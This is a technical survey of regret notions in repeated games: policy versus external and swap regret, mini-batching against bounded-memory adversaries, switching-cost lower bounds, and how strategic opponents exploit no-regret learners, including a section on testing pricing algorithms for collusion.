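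No learner can have both low external regret and low policy regret in this game. Against any move of the opponent, cooperating earns at least 0.2 less than defecting, so a learner with external regret R cooperates at most 5R times. It can earn more than 0.2 only in the first round and in rounds that follow a cooperative move. Over T rounds its payoff is therefore at most 0.2T + 0.8(5R + 1), and its policy regret is at least 0.4T − 4R − 0.8. If R grows more slowly than T, policy regret grows in proportion to T. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also constructs an environment in which a learner cannot achieve both.

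Poland and Hutter used tit-for-tat to make this point in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (2005), seven years before Arora and colleagues. They credit the observation to de Farias and Megiddo, who set aside regret minimisation in *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (2003) and studied how a player's actions affect the opponent's later ones. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm can induce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where earlier experts algorithms end up defecting. Arora and colleagues name one other forerunner, a 2002 paper by Merhav and others on losses that depend on recent actions.

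### Losses that nobody could have had

The external regret of 40 comes from comparing the cooperative learner with a player who earns 100 by defecting in every round while the opponent keeps cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the most anyone can earn is 60.4, by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. Arora and colleagues describe the standard comparator as a player who secretly makes different moves while the adversary keeps reacting to the original ones. They see no reason to care about this player's losses, because the situation can't arise.

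Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can lower its regret by reducing its own loss or by increasing the losses of its competitors. Always defecting increases the competitors' losses, because it provokes the opponent into retaliating, which cuts the cooperating comparator's payoff from 60 to 0.6. In a more extreme case, the adversary responds to one action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action is, in their words, only learning "how to make its competitors look bad". It loses 1 in every round after the first, yet its total regret is at most 1.

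This criticism applies equally to internal and swap regret, but the standard notions remain useful. Low external regret still guarantees the minimax value in a zero-sum game and about 0.2 per round in the prisoner's dilemma. The link between swap regret and correlated equilibrium also still holds, because it concerns only the moves the players made.

### Why no learner succeeds against every adversary

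A serious drawback of policy regret, as Arora and colleagues prove, is that for every learner, some adaptive adversary makes its policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds T.

Let y be an action that the learner plays in the first round with probability p > 0. The adversary sets all losses to 0 in the first round. From then on, every action has loss 1 if the learner's first action was y, and loss 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), whatever it does after the first round. A player who always chose some other action would have zero loss, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1).

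The adversary can cause more policy regret by sparing one action instead of punishing one. Let z be the action the learner is least likely to play first, so the probability that it starts with z is at most 1/N. If all later losses are 0 after a first move of z and 1 after any other, policy regret is at least (1 − 1/N)(T − 1). With ten actions, that is about 0.9 per round. In both cases all actions have the same loss in any round, so external, internal and swap regret are all 0.

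Many papers prove regret bounds of order √T against "adaptive" adversaries. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues caution that these bounds concern standard regret, so they do not contradict the impossibility result for policy regret.

The proof relies on an irreversible first move, as in Poland and Hutter's "heaven-hell" example, where a single curse brings maximum loss forever. But specific algorithms can also fail without an irreversible move. One is EXP3, a bandit version of exponential weights. An adversary that knows the algorithm can simulate it to calculate its current probabilities, then set each action's loss equal to its probability. Arora and colleagues report that EXP3's probabilities then approach 1/N for every action, so it loses about 1/N per round. If a player stuck to any one action, their total loss would grow more slowly than T, because the simulated EXP3 would move away from that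 action.

### Mini-batching against a bounded memory

If the adversary remembers only the last m actions, the learner can recover from any mistake within m rounds. Arora and colleagues use this to turn an algorithm for standard regret into one for policy regret. The learner divides play into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. At the start of each block, it gets an action from the original algorithm and plays it for the whole block. At the end, it gives the algorithm the block's average loss, and the algorithm treats the block as a single round.

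Let R(J) be a bound on the algorithm's standard external regret over J rounds. The theorem is that

policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

To prove it, fix a comparator that always plays y, and let J be the number of complete blocks. The algorithm's regret over these J "rounds" is at most R(J). Multiplying by τ to convert block averages into totals gives

learner's loss in the J blocks ≤ Q + τR(J),

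where Q is a sum over blocks. For each block, it contains the loss of a player who has the learner's actual history up to that point and then plays y for the whole block.

From round m + 1 of each block onwards, the current action and the m actions before it are all y, so the loss is the same as if the player had always played y. In the first m rounds, Q still mixes two histories, and its loss can differ from this one by at most 1 per round. Over the J blocks, Q is therefore at most Jm above the loss of always playing y. The fewer than τ rounds left after the last complete block add at most τ. Since J is at most T/τ, the bound follows.

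Longer blocks reduce the cost of these transitions but give the algorithm fewer rounds to learn from. For EXP3, Arora and colleagues use the bound R(J) = √(7JN ln N), which makes the first term √(7N ln N × Tτ). With τ = (T / (7N ln N))^(1/3), the total is

(m + 1)(7N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + τ.

With two actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds of play, the blocks are about 47 rounds long and the bound on policy regret is about 0.043 per round. EXP3's bound on external regret in the same setting is about 0.003 per round. More generally, the method turns standard regret of order T^q into policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)).

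Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round, so the theorem applies to it. In a block of 47 rounds, cooperating earns an average of at least 0.587 per round, even if the learner defected in the previous block, while defecting earns an average of at most 0.217. An algorithm that receives only these averages learns to cooperate, and the bound guarantees it at least 0.6 − 0.043 = 0.557 per round over a million rounds. Blocks of three rounds are long enough for cooperation to earn more than defection, whatever the learner did in the previous block.

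The theorem requires a bound R that holds against adaptive adversaries, because the first few losses in a block depend on the learner's action in the previous block. The standard bounds against adaptive adversaries are therefore useful here, even though they mean little by themselves. A learner that knows m can leave the first m rounds of each block out of its average, and then a bound against oblivious adversaries is enough.

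Knowing m also helps in choosing the block length. With blocks of 47 rounds, the bound for two actions and a million rounds rises to 0.235 per round if the adversary remembers ten rounds. Blocks of about 345 rounds would reduce it to 0.087. With the best block length, the bound grows only with the cube root of m.

Poland and Hutter had earlier used blocks that grow over time, so that they eventually become longer than any fixed memory. Their method can choose among infinitely many experts, but it learns extremely slowly. In their main result, block t lasts t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down, so it takes about 43 million blocks to reach one that lasts three rounds.

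### How restrictive a bounded memory is

Bounded memory is still a common assumption. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), for example, the opponent's strategy depends only on the learner's last m strategies. Liu and colleagues object that assuming bounded memory can be too restrictive in repeated games. Even if every player has a short memory, an early deviation changes what the opponents see later, and so can affect their play for much longer than m rounds.

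An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate in the first round, and afterwards only if both players cooperated in the round before. This opponent needs to remember only one round. But if the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and then keeps defecting because of its own last move. Its behaviour depends on everything the learner has ever done, so it isn't an m-memory-bounded adversary for any m. A learner using mini-batches would permanently end cooperation the first time it tried a block of defection. The theorem therefore covers only opponents who stop reacting to a learner's move after a fixed number of rounds, which excludes some opponents with short memories.

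According to Arora and colleagues, De Farias and Megiddo's analysis in *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (2006) similarly assumes that a player can estimate the true value of any constant action, at any point in the game, by repeating it long enough.

### Policy Φ-regret

Swap regret and policy regret against constant actions detect different mistakes. A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has no swap regret, but its policy regret is 39.2. In the earlier example with four actions, if the losses would have changed after round 50 whatever the learner did, its policy regret is −15, even though swapping actions would have reduced the learner's loss by 15.

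Arora and colleagues' policy version of Φ-regret combines the two standards:

policy Φ-regret = max over φ in Φ of E[Σₜ (fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(φ(X₁), …, φ(Xₜ)))].

If Φ contains only constant functions, this is ordinary policy regret. If Φ contains all functions, it is policy swap regret, which detects the mistakes in both examples. Policy swap regret is also zero for a learner that always cooperates against tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary swap regret is 40.

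Mini-batching works here too, with the same bound, if R(J) now bounds the original algorithm's Φ-regret. The proof is nearly the same because when the learner plays an action x throughout a block, the comparator plays φ(x) throughout it, so after the first m rounds of a block the losses no longer depend on earlier blocks. If a bandit algorithm has swap regret of order N√T against adaptive adversaries, its mini-batched version has policy swap regret of order (NT)^(2/3) for fixed m.

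Policy regret is still artificial in one way, because the environment reacts to the altered play while the learner's original actions stay as they were. A learner that had really followed φ would have seen different losses and might have chosen different actions later.

The theorem also extends to comparators that change action up to s times. Each change can invalidate the comparison in at most one block, so s changes add at most sτ to the bound. Against tit-for-tat, a comparator with one change can cooperate until the last round and then defect, so a learner that always cooperates has policy regret of 0.4 by this standard. Liu and colleagues also allow strategies such as tit-for-tat as comparators.

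### Why bandit learners cannot beat T^(2/3)

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better method could improve the T^(2/3) bound on policy regret to the √T of standard regret. Later work showed that no method can, even if the environment's only reaction is a switching cost of 1, like the investor's commission. Since a constant comparator never switches, policy regret in this case is the learner's standard regret plus the number of times it switched.

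Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for bandit feedback with two actions. The loss of action 1 follows a random walk with steps of about 1 in each round. A coin flip at the start decides whether the loss of action 2 is always T^(−1/3) higher or always T^(−1/3) lower. A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, which is the same in both cases. It gets information about which action is better only when it switches, because the change in loss then includes the gap between the actions as well as a random step.

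With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01. Detecting it when the random steps have size 1 takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the learner's loss. A learner that switches much less often cannot tell which action is better, so it plays the worse one about half the time and loses about 5,000. Either way, the learner's regret is of order T^(2/3).

The usual theory assumes losses between 0 and 1, but the random walk in this proof typically drifts about 1,000 from its starting point over a million rounds. This is a technical weakness. Shrinking the steps to about 0.001 would keep the walk in range, but a learner could then detect the gap of 0.01 at its first switch. Replacing the walk with independent noise would also keep the losses in range, but a learner could then detect the gap with one switch, by playing each action for a long time and comparing the averages.

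In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) solved this problem with a multi-scale random walk. Each round t has an earlier round as its parent, and its value is the parent's value plus a random step. The parent's number is t in binary with the last 1 changed to a 0. For example, the parent of round 180 (10110100) is round 176 (10110000), whose own chain of parents is 160, 128 and 0, so the value in round 180 is the sum of four random steps. No value is the sum of more than log₂ T + 1 steps, which is 20 for a million rounds, so small steps keep the losses in range with high probability.

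The links between rounds also limit how much a learner can find out from each switch. A round helps identify the better action only if the learner played a different action in its parent round, which requires a switch between the two. Each switch falls between the two rounds of at most log₂ T + 1 such pairs. The steps can therefore stay large enough to hide the gap, and the learner needs many switches to find it. The resulting lower bound is of order N^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log T, with all losses between 0 and 1.

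The construction also shows that low standard regret can require frequent switching between actions. If a bandit algorithm guarantees standard regret of order T^α, some sequence of losses forces it to switch about T^(2−2α) times, ignoring logarithmic factors. EXP3 has α = 1/2, so an adversary can make it switch in a substantial share of rounds.

In November 2026, Gan, in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, determined the best possible rate up to a constant:

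N^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (log(2 + T/N))^(2/3),

or T if that is smaller. Simple mini-batching is therefore not quite optimal for switching costs. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within blocks and gives more weight to losses just before and after a switch, which are the most informative ones against a multi-scale random walk. The improvement matters only for extremely long play, because the constant in the proof is 310. For two actions and a million rounds, mini-batching still has the better guarantee, at 0.043 per round compared with about 0.7.

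The lower bound also depends on the losses being correlated over time. If each round's losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a learner can try each remaining action in one long run, drop the ones that do clearly worse, and repeat. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that about log log T such stages are enough for regret of nearly √T, including the penalty for switching actions.

### Switching costs under full information

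With full information, the learner can compare actions without switching, and the best possible regret with switching costs is of order √T. Dekel and colleagues cite two algorithms that achieve this rate, one by Kalai and Vempala and one by Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler.

The second is a lazy form of exponential weights. Ordinary exponential weights draws a new action in every round, so it may keep switching between two actions of similar quality. The lazy version keeps its current action i with probability (1 − η)^ℓ(i), the factor that has just multiplied the weight of i. Otherwise it draws a new action in proportion to the new weights.

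This leaves the probability of each action in each round unchanged. If the old probabilities were proportional to the old weights, the probability that the learner had action i and keeps it is proportional to the new weight of i. Fresh draws are also proportional to the new weights, so the overall probabilities are too. Expected losses are therefore the same as before. The probability of a fresh draw is at most η in each round, so switching adds at most ηT to the earlier bound of ηT + (ln N)/η, and the best η gives a total of 2√(2T ln N). For two actions and a million rounds, that is about 0.0024 per round.

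This argument requires an adversary that fixes the losses, excluding switching costs, in advance. According to Altschuler and Talwar's *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018), an adaptive adversary can force regret proportional to T when switching is costly. For example, with two actions and a switching cost of 1, it can assign a loss of 1 to the action the learner played in the previous round and 0 to the other. The learner then loses 1 in every round after the first, whether it stays or switches. One of the two actions has a realised loss of at most about T/2, so external regret is at least about T/2. Policy regret, however, is close to 0, because a player who never switched would also have lost 1 in nearly every round.

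Full information does not help as much against more general reactions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for an adversary with a memory of two rounds. In each round, the adversary gives all actions the same loss, equal to the loss, including any switching cost, that the learner would have incurred in the previous round of a bandit problem. Seeing the losses of all actions gives the learner no extra information because they are identical. The learner knows the losses other actions would have incurred after its own history, but not after a different one.

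The table gives the best possible rates for policy regret against constant actions, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left the remaining gap open in 2013.

| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, plus switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of one round | Between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
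| Fixed memory of two or more rounds | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unbounded memory | T | T |

### Feedback between the two extremes

A learner often sees the losses of some actions but not others. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when switching is costly, regret stays at √T if and only if, for every pair of actions, playing at least one reveals the losses of both. If some pair fails this condition, but the learner can still observe each action's loss by playing some action, the rate is T^(2/3).

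The simplest case has two actions, such as a commuter's choice between a main road, where a display shows the travel times on both roads, and a back road with no display. If the back road is usually faster, she has to switch to the main road and lose time to check whether that is still true. Checking for a fixed number of days at a time, as in mini-batching, gives regret of order T^(2/3).

A better method is for her to use the display to decide how long each check lasts. On each day that starts with her on the back road, she begins a check with a small probability κ. She then stays on the main road as long as its total travel time since the check began is lower than the back road's. Compared with staying on the back road, each check adds at most one unit of loss and two switches, so all the checks together add at most about 3κT. If the main road becomes permanently better, she misses on average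 at most 1/κ chances to start a check that would last until the end. With κ = 1/√T, both amounts are of order √T.

With more actions, regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, does not require an action that reveals every loss. It is still possible, for example, if action 1 reveals the losses of actions 1 and 2, action 2 those of 2 and 3, and action 3 those of 3 and 1. Having an action that reveals every loss also does not guarantee this rate. If actions 1 and 2 each reveal only their own loss and action 3 reveals all three, the rate is T^(2/3), because to compare actions 1 and 2 the learner must either switch between them or play action 3, which may be much worse than both.

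## Whether a strategic opponent can exploit the learner

Tit-for-tat reacts to the learner's moves by a fixed rule, but an opponent with its own goals can plan its moves to steer the learner if it knows how the learner's algorithm works. Low external regret often doesn't protect the learner from this, while low swap regret limits what the opponent can gain.

### The Stackelberg payoff

In the following game, the opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell shows the opponent's payoff, then the learner's:

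| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the opponent whatever the learner does, so the only Nash equilibrium is Up against Left, which gives each player 1. But if the opponent could publicly commit to Down, the learner would reply with Right, and the opponent would get 2. The opponent can do better still by committing to play Up and Down with probability 1/2 each. The learner then averages 0.5 from either column, and if it chooses Right, the opponent averages 2.5. If Up were any more likely, the learner would switch to Left. The opponent's Stackelberg payoff is therefore 2.5, the most it can get by committing to a mixed strategy when the learner best-responds and breaks ties in the opponent's favour.

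The opponent doesn't have to announce its commitment to a learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any learner with low external regret, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mix of the learner's other actions always does at least as well. In the example, the opponent can play Up with probability 0.49 in every round. Right then earns the learner 0.51 per round and Left earns 0.49, so a learner with external regret R plays Left in at most 50R rounds, and the opponent averages nearly 2.49 per round.

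This result applies to a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the opponent gets less than its Stackelberg payoff. The usual definition of that payoff assumes that the other players respond with a Nash equilibrium, but learners may end up in a correlated equilibrium instead.

### Selling to a buyer who learns

An opponent that changes its play over time can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg payoff. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed this for mean-based learners, which include exponential weights and EXP3. A mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ if that action's total payoff so far is more than γT behind the best action's, where γ goes to zero as T grows.

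In their example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each value. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, and no other fixed price does better.

The seller lets the buyer bid either 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which gets the item. A bid of 1 costs nothing in the first half of the T rounds and 1 in the second half. When the item is worth 1, the buyer never loses by bidding 1. When it is worth 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second. The total gain stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps bidding 1. When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer switches to 0 only around round 2T/3, when the losses have cancelled the gains from the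 first half.

The seller earns 1 in every round between T/2 and 2T/3, which comes to T/6. In the last third of the rounds, it sells half the time and earns another T/6. Its total revenue is T/3, compared with T/4 from a fixed price. The buyer has no external regret, because no fixed bid would have done better for any of the three values. With more possible bids and carefully timed free periods, the seller can collect nearly T/2, the item's entire value to the buyer.

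Paying 1 for an item worth 1/2 is a mistake, but Braverman and colleagues point out that this is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since a buyer can't tell whether a run of high prices is the new norm or an anomaly. Refusing to bid above the item's value only partly protects the buyer. The seller can start with a minimum bid of 1/2 and lower it to 1/4 after a third of the rounds. When the item is worth 1, the buyer should then switch to the lower bid, but the higher bid has the larger total payoff until the last round. The seller's revenue is 7T/24, still more than T/4.

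### A game with three actions

Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in an ordinary game without private values. Here ε is a small positive number, and the opponent again chooses the row:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent earns a positive amount only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it commits to Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent loses 2. At 1/2 or below, every column gives the opponent at most 0 on average. Its Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

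Now let the opponent play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Take ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, and simplify the learner so that it always plays the action with the highest total so far:

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
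| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

The opponent averages 0.9 per round instead of 0, and the average approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The learner earns 0 in total, as much as the best fixed action would have earned, so it has no external regret. Its mistake is to play Right for 4,500 rounds in which Mid would have earned 1 each time. It doesn't switch to Mid because Mid's total still includes the losses from the first half.

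The same two phases work against every mean-based learner, so the opponent doesn't need to know exactly which algorithm it faces. Finding the best plan is harder. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's totals as a position that the opponent moves, and they left open how to compute the best path. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that optimising the whole course of play against a given learner can be computationally hard, although the Stackelberg payoff of a two-player game given as a table is easy to compute. This hardness gives the learner little protection, since a simple plan can already be very profitable for the opponent.

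### Why low swap regret caps the opponent's payoff

A learner with low swap regret evaluates Right only on the rounds when it plays Right. In Blum and Mansour's method, the copy assigned to Right has almost no record from the first half, so it soon shifts to Mid because Mid is better. The opponent then loses 2 per round.

The general proof also groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let V be the opponent's Stackelberg payoff. For each action b, let n(b) be the number of rounds on which the learner plays b, and let α(b) be the opponent's average mix of actions on those rounds. Let r(b) be the extra payoff per round the learner would have earned on those rounds by playing the best reply to α(b) instead of b. The best swap replaces each b with that reply, so swap regret is Σ n(b)r(b).

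If r(b) is zero, b is a best reply to α(b). The opponent could have committed to α(b) and received the same reply, so it averages at most V on those rounds. If r(b) is small but positive, b is nearly a best reply, and Hartline bounds what the opponent can gain from the difference. Consider all the mixes to which b is within r of a best reply. The opponent's highest payoff from these mixes is the solution of a linear program in which r only loosens the constraints. As a function of r, it consists of finitely many straight segments, so it is at most V + Cr for some constant C that depends on the game. Adding up over the learner's actions gives

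opponent's total payoff ≤ Σ n(b)[V + C r(b)] = VT + C × swap regret.

If swap regret grows more slowly than T, the opponent's average payoff therefore can't stay above V by any fixed amount.

In the game with three actions, V is 0 and C is 2. The learner's swap regret was 4,500, so the bound on the opponent's total earnings is 9,000, exactly what the opponent earned. Blum and Mansour's method would have kept swap regret below about 730, after adjusting for payoffs that range over two units instead of one. That would have limited the opponent to about 0.15 per round.

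The constant C can be very large. In Hartline's example, the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns ε if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The opponent's Stackelberg payoff is 0, but each time the learner plays Left against Up, the learner loses only ε while the opponent gains 1. With ε = 0.01, a swap regret of 30 could let the opponent gain 3,000.

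In some games, low external regret is enough to prevent a strategic opponent from exploiting the learner. Deng and colleagues prove this for games where the learner has two actions and for constant-sum games. With two actions, the learner's external and swap regret are nearly the same. In constant-sum games, low external regret guarantees the learner its minimax value.

An opponent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to find its best commitment by experiment, which can be easier if the learner has low swap regret. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which this takes polynomially many rounds in the number of actions against any learner with low swap regret, but exponentially many against mean-based learners.

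### Why low swap regret is also necessary

The converse is easiest to see using an algorithm's menu, an idea from *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024). Any course of play can be summarised in a table of how often each pair of actions occurred. The menu is the set of all tables that an opponent can bring about against the algorithm in the long run, together with their averages. The table determines both players' average payoffs, so a learner that commits to an algorithm in effect lets the opponent pick its favourite table from the menu.

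If a learner has low swap regret, its menu contains only averages of best-reply tables, in which the opponent plays a fixed mix and the learner plays a best reply to it. Every learner with low external regret must offer these tables, because it learns to best-respond if the opponent never changes its mix. All algorithms with low swap regret therefore have the same menu, which is the smallest that a learner with low external regret can offer. These algorithms may approach the menu at very different speeds, but in the long run an opponent can get the same results against all of them.

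Suppose an algorithm's menu contains a table outside this smallest menu. Since the smallest menu is convex, some linear function is higher at that table than anywhere in the smallest menu. An opponent whose payoffs are given by this function earns more from that table than from any best-reply table, and so more than its Stackelberg payoff. A learner that doesn't know its opponent's payoffs can therefore rule out exploitation only by keeping its swap regret low.

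### Profile swap regret

Swap regret is harder to define in polytope games, which include games with private information and games with a tree of moves. For example, if a strategy consists of two probabilities, (1/2, 1/2) is an even mix of the plans (0, 0) and (1, 1), and also of (0, 1) and (1, 0). These mixes earn the same payoffs, yet swapping plans can improve one and not the other. Treating each complete plan as a separate action removes the ambiguity, but reaching low swap regret can then take exponentially many rounds.

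Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, instead define a notion of regret that is just strict enough to prevent exploitation. Let xₜ and yₜ be the strategies of the learner and the opponent in round t, and let xₜ ⊗ yₜ be the table of products of their coordinates. The average of these tables determines both players' average payoffs, as the frequencies of action pairs did before. Now write the average table as a mixture of tables xₖ ⊗ yₖ with weights λₖ, using any strategies xₖ and yₖ, whether or not the players used them. With u as the learner's payoff,

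profile swap regret = T × min over all such mixtures of Σₖ λₖ [max over x′ of u(x′, yₖ) − u(xₖ, yₖ)].

Profile swap regret is zero exactly when the average table is a mixture of best-reply tables, so both halves of the earlier argument still apply. Low profile swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient to prevent exploitation in polytope games. In games with ordinary action sets, profile swap regret equals swap regret.

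Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm whose profile swap regret is of order √T, although calculating the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler algorithm. The learner pairs each round with a hypothetical best-reply table and keeps a running total of the differences between the actual and hypothetical tables. It chooses its strategy so that, whatever the opponent does, the new difference makes an angle of at least 90° with this total. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total then grows at most in proportion to √T, so average play approaches the best-reply tables.

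Learners that see only their own payoffs, and not the opponent's strategies, need a stricter standard than low profile swap regret to be safe from exploitation. The link between swap regret and correlated equilibrium also holds only partly for profile swap regret. In some polytope games, players with low profile swap regret can reach outcomes that no mediator could bring about by recommending strategies to all of them.

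### Pricing algorithms and collusion

Many online sellers let algorithms set their prices, and experiments have found that some of these algorithms learn to charge more than competitive prices. Hartline describes two ways this can happen. In 2020 Calvano and others studied Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. When the algorithm remembered the previous round, it learned a pattern like tit-for-tat that kept prices high. Nobody had programmed it to collude, so inspecting its code would have revealed no intent to collude. Other studies found high prices even when the algorithms had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish a rival. These algorithms treated their payoffs as draws from a fixed distribution, even though their rivals' prices were changing.

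In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a test that counts a seller as competitive if its swap regret vanishes. The test doesn't require access to the seller's code, and any seller can pass it with known algorithms, whatever its rivals do. It also lets sellers use private information about demand. This relies on an idea from Camara, Hartline and Johnsen that a seller reveals it has learned something when it changes its price, and low swap regret shows that it used the information well. Hartline argues that a test based on external regret would be too weak, because a rival could manipulate the seller into outcomes that are worse for consumers.

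The test needs a lot of data. Up to a constant factor, the number of rounds is

(kp / αr)² × log(k/δ),

where k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest price, α is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, r is the regret the regulator tolerates, and δ is the chance of error. The test passes sellers with average regret up to r and fails those above 2r. With ten prices up to 1, α = 0.05, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 85 million rounds if the constant is 1. The regulator may also not know the seller's costs. It then has to assume the costs that make the seller's regret lowest, so high prices can pass if they would be competitive for a seller with higher costs. Hartline reports a simulation with Q-learning in which this happened.

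A rule against threats would be simpler, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices can arise without any threat. The following game shows how this is possible. Two sellers each choose a price, and each cell shows the profit of seller 1, then that of seller 2:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 6, 0 |
| Medium | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| High | 0, 6 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

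The high price always earns less than the medium price, and once neither seller charges the high price, the medium price always earns less than the low one. In the only correlated equilibrium, therefore, both sellers charge the low price and earn 2 each. But suppose seller 1 charges the high price in every round, whatever seller 2 does, and seller 2 is a learner with low swap regret. Seller 2 learns to charge the medium price and earns 7, while seller 1 earns 3. Both earn more than in equilibrium, and consumers pay more.

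Seller 2 passes the test, although it benefits most from the high prices. Seller 1 fails because a low price would have earned 5 against the medium prices its rival charged. But its policy regret against constant prices is close to zero, since seller 2 would have responded to any other constant price by charging the low price.

Hartline accepts that people can disagree about whether such a seller is colluding. The seller's behaviour looks exactly like that of an ignorant seller who charges too much by mistake. The swap-regret test classifies both as uncompetitive, so high prices without threats are a stronger objection to a ban on threats than to the test. But the example shows that regulators can't rely on the test to keep prices competitive unless every seller has to pass it.

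### What the cap does for the learner

Limiting the opponent's payoff does not necessarily increase the learner's. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms by the learner's payoff. They assume that the learner knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's, and that the opponent responds to the learner's algorithm with the plan that maximizes its own long-run payoff. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some, ignoring differences that grow more slowly than T.

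Every algorithm with low swap regret is Pareto-optimal. In many games, exponential weights and other algorithms in its family are not. But the algorithm that improves on exponential weights often has high swap regret too, and infinitely many quite different algorithms are Pareto-optimal. A learner can start from the smallest menu and add tables that would benefit the learner if the opponent chose them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses an exploitable algorithm.

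The first game in this section shows how much a learner can give up by keeping its regret low. The opponent can get nearly 2.5 per round against any learner with low external regret. The two payoffs never add up to more than 3, so the learner gets at most about 0.5 when the opponent maximizes its own payoff. Low swap regret doesn't help, because it only keeps the opponent from getting much more than its Stackelberg payoff, which is 2.5 in this game.

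A learner that always played Left would do twice as well, getting 1 per round, because an opponent that knew its strategy would choose Up rather than earn nothing from Down. The learner would in effect be making the commitment itself. But it would have to know the opponent's payoffs to know that this works. Against an opponent that preferred Down, always playing Left would earn the learner nothing, while a learner with low regret would switch to Right and earn nearly 1 per round.

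## What can be learned against opponents who respond to history

Always playing Left does well only because the opponent responds to it, and policy regret accounts for such responses. Mini-batching keeps policy regret low when the adversary's memory is bounded. But we may also want low external regret, and a comparison with strategies that respond to the opponent, such as tit-for-tat, as well as with fixed actions.

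### When external and policy regret conflict

Against tit-for-tat, a learner has to choose between low external regret and low policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that the two can conflict, using an environment where the learner plays 0 or 1 each round. If the learner played 1 in both of the previous two rounds, it gets 1/2 for playing 1 and 1 for playing 0. Otherwise it gets 0 for either action.

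Always playing 1 earns 1/2 in every round from the third on. With the history held fixed, playing 0 would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so external regret is about T/2. The learner can avoid this regret by repeating the cycle 1, 1, 0, which earns 1 in every third round. Neither fixed action would have earned more after the same histories. But the cycle's average payoff is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for always playing 1, so its policy regret is about T/6.

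No learner can keep both regrets low. Let R be its external regret. Whenever the learner gets 1/2, playing 0 would have earned 1/2 more, so these rounds contribute at most R to its payoff. It can get 1 in at most a third of the rounds, because it has to play 1 twice beforehand. Its total payoff is therefore at most T/3 + R, while always playing 1 would have earned T/2 − 1. Hence

external regret + policy regret ≥ T/6 − 1.

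The published proof claims that a learner with low external regret has policy regret of nearly T/2, because such a learner earns almost nothing. The cycle 1, 1, 0 shows that this figure is too high, but the theorem still holds because it only requires policy regret proportional to T.

### Opponents whose play changes slowly

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* argues that such environments may not arise in practice, because real opponents usually pursue their own payoffs. If both players use ordinary learning algorithms, each can have low regret by both standards.

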